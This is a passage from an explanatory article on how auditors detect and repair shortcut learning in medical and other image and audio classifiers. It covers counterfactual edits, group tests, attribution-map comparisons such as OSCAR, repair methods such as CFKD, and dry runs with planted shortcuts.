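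An auditor can reduce this problem by asking readers to mark unwanted changes and analyzing only the clean pairs. If 40% of 300 pairs had unwanted changes, 180 would remain. If the model's decision changed in none of those, the upper limit on the rate of changed decisions would be 1.7% instead of 1%. The auditor can also pass X-rays through the generator without requesting any change, to see how much the processing alone affects the output.

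For an auditor who wants to rule out reliance, edits that change too little are more dangerous than edits that change too much, which mostly produce false alarms. For example, painting over a hospital's tag leaves the scanner's noise and contrast in place. If the output stays the same, the auditor can rule out reliance on the tag for those images, but not reliance on the hospital, because the model may still detect it from the noise and contrast.

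The edited images also helped with training. A network trained on both real and edited X-rays had an AUC of 0.92 for hernia on one dataset, compared with 0.82 for a similar network trained only on real ones. But the tool was asked for only one disease per image, and the new network learned to underestimate other diseases whenever one was present.

### Comparing real patients

When nobody can edit a trait convincingly, an auditor can compare groups of real cases. The informative groups are those where the trait does not match the label, such as the untagged sick patients and tagged healthy patients whom the tag rule misclassified.

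*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) shows that ordinary testing can completely miss a network's reliance on a spurious trait. In one task, the network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background matched the answer in 98% of the images. The network's accuracy was 97.5% on validation images with the same correlation, but 1.8% in the worst group of a balanced test set.

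The group test has to use new images, and enough of them in each group. The same network classified every training image correctly in every group, because it had memorized the few exceptions to the pattern. The validation set had only two images in each of the groups that broke the pattern, and a network that guesses will get both right a quarter of the time.

Even a large group test is weaker evidence than a good set of counterfactual pairs, because real groups differ in more than the trait. Sick patients without a tag may have milder disease, which would lower accuracy in that group even if the model ignored tags. If their disease is more obvious, accuracy could be high even if the model relies on tags.

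### Varying how much a model encodes

Shortcut testing is another approach that needs no edited images. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues introduced it in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They train a series of models for the same task, varying how strongly each one encodes a trait such as the patient's age. They then check whether differences in performance between patient groups grow as the encoding gets stronger.

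Suppose the model that encodes age least detects a disease 2 percentage points more often in old patients than in young ones, and the model that encodes age most detects it 10 points more often. This suggests that the models use age as a shortcut. If the gap is 6 points in every model, it probably has another cause, such as the disease being harder to see in young patients. The test covers a family of models from one training procedure, so it gives weaker evidence about a single finished model that the auditor cannot retrain.

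The deliberate variation matters because a single measurement of how strongly a network encodes a trait is a poor guide to whether the network relies on it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs using two versions of the data. In one, nearly all patients with fluid were women and nearly all others were men. In the other, the sexes were balanced. A simple model could recover the patient's sex from a ResNet-50's features with an AUC of 0.92 after training on the imbalanced data and 0.91 after training on the balanced data. Yet the ResNet-50 trained on the imbalanced data had an accuracy of only 26% in its worst group, far below that of the one trained on the balanced data. With a different architecture, InceptionV3, balancing the data did reduce the AUC, from 0.88 to 0.76.

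### Finding where a named trait enters

A hospital may record each patient's sex without anyone knowing which part of an X-ray reveals it. Achara and colleagues developed a method called OSCAR to find out. It compares attribution maps from three networks:

- the network being audited
- a network trained to predict the trait, such as sex
- a reference network trained for the audited task on data in which the trait and the label are roughly unrelated

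The software divides the images into regions, ranks the regions in each map by their average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then computes

ρ = corr(e₁, e₂)

where e₁ is the part of the audited network's ranking that the reference network's ranking does not predict, and e₂ is the same for the trait network. Suppose that all three networks favor the center of the picture because the edges are blank. The subtraction removes this shared preference. A high ρ then means that the audited network favors the same regions as the trait network to a degree that the reference network does not explain.

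For networks with a strong sex shortcut, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.97 on face photographs and chest X-rays, and 0.89 on brain scans. It fell as the team added training images that broke the correlation, eventually becoming negative on the photographs, where the task was to recognize blond hair, and falling toward 0 on the X-rays. The team suggests that this difference distinguishes local traits from diffuse ones. If the signs of sex are always in the lower part of the face, a network with better training data can consistently shift away from that part, but if they are spread over the whole image, there is no particular region to avoid.

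The team is cautious about this interpretation. Fluid can appear in different places in different patients, which could also blur the pattern. One architecture's maps also suggested a more localized cue than the other's on the same X-rays, so "diffuse" may describe how a network uses a trait as much as the trait itself.

An intervention gives firmer support for the face maps. The researchers weakened the network's internal features in the regions that OSCAR linked to sex and strengthened those in the regions it linked to hair. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75% for ResNet-50 and from 17% to 38% for InceptionV3. When they shifted the same map to the wrong places, ResNet-50's average worst-group accuracy stayed at 21%. On the X-rays, the correct map changed accuracy only slightly, from 26% to 30% in one network and from 35% to 33% in the other.

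A single map for a whole dataset can hide a cue that the network uses in only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore made the same comparison for each image separately and described each map as a mixture of eight recurring patterns. On chest X-rays, some patterns were concentrated around the shadow of the breast, which is a more specific possible shortcut than sex. For one pattern in the face photographs, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, a combination rare in the training data.

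To test the maps, the researchers covered the one-eighth of each image with the highest shortcut scores. In vision transformers, this narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 7 percentage points on X-rays but widened it by 4 points on faces. Covering random regions widened the gap by 23 points on X-rays and 9 points on faces, so any covering can disturb a network. The researchers warn that a high score is not causal evidence. A region also scores high if both networks rank it *lower* than expected.

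OSCAR and its successor both need labels for the trait, so someone must have named it already.

### Pooling maps when nobody has named the trait

Collecting explanations over many images can suggest traits to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues' method groups saliency maps by which parts of the image they highlight, so a watermark that appears in different corners would probably end up in several groups. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* avoids this by using tables in which all segments that the software labels "watermark" share one row, wherever they appear.

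In a test with horses and zebras, the watermark had an average attribution of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane. This is weak evidence by itself, because in *Feature salience* watermarks stood out even in the maps of networks that had never learned to use them. Comparing two networks is more informative. *Feature salience* trained one network on photographs in which each action had a typical setting, such as a rock wall for climbing, and another on more varied photographs. For all three actions shown in the paper, the second network gave more attribution to the person and generally less to the setting.

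The researchers chose which segments to look for in ordinary photographs by asking ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts of each class and then editing the list. Such a list is unlikely to include image compression or scanner noise.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for suspicious locations instead of named objects. A vision transformer processes a photograph as 196 square patches and can run with some of them missing. The researchers remove one patch at a time, which avoids the artificial gray squares of ordinary occlusion, and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. They then compute

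score = (largest fall from a patch outside the object's box) / (largest fall from a patch inside it)

They applied this to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. On images that all three networks classified correctly, the average score was 0.64 for the network trained with labels, and 0.35 and 0.68 for two networks of the same design whose initial training used no labels. They used high scores to find photographs in which the patches that most influenced the network covered a watermark.

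Some high scores also had harmless explanations. In photographs of rapeseed, the box sometimes surrounded a few plants although the whole field was rapeseed. The class "space bar" had one of the highest averages, 4.99 for the network trained with labels. The object is tiny, and its photographs are almost the same as those of typewriter keyboards. In other cases the suspicion was justified, for example when networks focused on the player instead of the ball. A person has to inspect the images to tell these cases apart.

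A score below 1 does not establish that the prediction is based on the object, although Kang and colleagues interpret it that way. If a network recognizes a waterbird by the water, removing one patch of water leaves many others, so each removal may have little effect. The score can then be low for the same reason that occluding the disease and the tag one at a time gave each a score of 0.

### Putting the candidates into words

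Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, went a step further and had software describe what the explanations had in common. They trained sound classifiers on recordings in which one class always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. The procedure has four steps:

1. Silence or mask parts of a recording to find out which moments affect the classifier's output, and keep the most important 10%.
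2. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
3. Have a language model extract five recurring concepts from each model's descriptions of 30 recordings.
4. Keep the concepts on which at least three of the six models agree.

The researchers tested each classifier with and without the second sound to find out which shortcuts it had actually learned. Recall here is the average of how often the classifier recognized the target class and how often it correctly rejected the others.

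| Class and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | none about clocks |

Four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the procedure identified three of the sounds. The result "Continuous Sound" would at least give an auditor a reason to listen to the bird recordings.

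The procedure raised no false alarms about the planted sounds, but most of the cases did not really test for them. Five comparison classifiers produced no concepts for these sounds, but Bolaños and colleagues had excluded the sounds from the recordings, so the language models had nothing to describe. The dog classifier is the only case in which the sound was present and the classifier did not seem to depend on it. The comparison classifier for applause also produced the concepts "Beep" and "Explosion". The researchers trace "Explosion" to language models that misidentified applause and "Beep" to music that had been cut short. They suggest that such concepts could reveal further shortcuts, but a concept is evidence of reliance only if removing the sound changes the output.

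### Letting the model choose the change

Software can also alter an image until the model's answer changes, and a person can then look at what was altered. Unlike an attribution map, the altered image shows which property of a region matters. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining* (Han, Žigutytė et al., 2023) presents DiffChest, a network that both classifies and generates chest X-rays. DiffChest altered X-rays of healthy patients until it would diagnose a given disease. A radiologist who examined the results found drainage tubes, wires and catheters, which are signs of treatment rather than disease.

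Three radiologists then looked for such items in real X-rays and found them in about 12 of 30 with fluid around the lungs and 5 of 30 with a collapsed lung. This confirms that the items occur alongside the diagnoses, but not how much each one affects the classifier, because the generated images changed the signs of disease at the same time. Adding only a tube to an X-ray would test the tube's effect.

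Delzer and Bender compared ways to repair a model once someone has found a shortcut. They used nine datasets of faces, tissue samples, ovarian follicles and artificial squares. Most had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and very few of those broke the correlation between label and trait. The table shows each method's accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of label and trait and then over the nine datasets. Methods that need trait labels were given correct ones. The last three methods build on explanation techniques.

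| Method | How it repairs the model | What people must supply | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 64.7% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on groups of equal size | Trait labels for a balanced set | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with large errors | Trait labels for all images | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the trait's direction from the activations | Trait labels for a representative sample | 75.2% |
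| RR-ClArC | Penalizes sensitivity to that direction | Trait labels for a representative sample | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Adds altered images with corrected labels to the training data | A judgment on every altered image | 84.1% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) performed best on six of the nine datasets. It generates images that change the model's answer, and an expert judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it has not, the model was responding to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the image to the training data with its original label. A real advantage of this method is that nobody has to name the trait in advance.

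However, the expert must make many judgments, 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images with four altered versions of each. The study used a network trained on balanced data in place of the expert, but a developer who had such a network would not need to repair the other one. Bender also co-invented CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Repairing a model does not prove that the reliance is gone, so a repaired model needs the same tests as any other. On one version of the tissue images, CFKD left the average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42% to 36%. On one version of the face photographs, it was the best method but still left accuracy in the worst group at 51%.

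Delzer and Bender also tried grouping attribution maps with Lapuschkin and colleagues' method instead of using people's trait labels. For four of the nine datasets, the groups were not good enough to use. Some of the others took extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have found the same groups. All nine models had clear shortcuts, so failing to find a suspicious group does not show that a model has no shortcut.

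### Dry runs with a planted shortcut

Zhou and colleagues' advice to try an explanation method first on networks with a known shortcut amounts to a dry run. If the worry is a scanner's noise pattern, it might look like this:

1. Add an imitation of the noise to one class in a copy of the training data.
2. Train several networks on this copy and several on unaltered data, using the same architecture as the model under audit.
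3. Use counterfactual pairs to confirm which networks rely on the noise.
4. Show the explanations to people who do not know which network is which, and count their misses and false alarms.

The number of networks tested matters as much as the number of pairs. If people catch the shortcut in all ten networks, the miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. At that miss rate, if a model has a 30% prior probability of a shortcut and the method has a 10% false-alarm rate, a clean explanation lowers the probability only to 11%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 networks without a miss.

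The audio study is close to a trial run, although it used each pair of sounds only once. The procedure identified three of four learned shortcuts, which is compatible with a miss rate from 1% to 81%.

A good result applies only to the kind of shortcut the auditor planted, as SHAP's uneven results with tags and bright lines showed. The audio procedure found speech, which has an obvious name, but could describe wind only as a continuous sound. The strength of the shortcut matters too. Researchers usually plant artifacts that almost determine the label, whereas a real model may use a scanner's noise only in doubtful cases.

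Dry runs also require the auditor to have thought of the trait. An auditor who had overlooked the resizing routine in Kauffmann and colleagues' study would not have planted a shortcut to imitate it.
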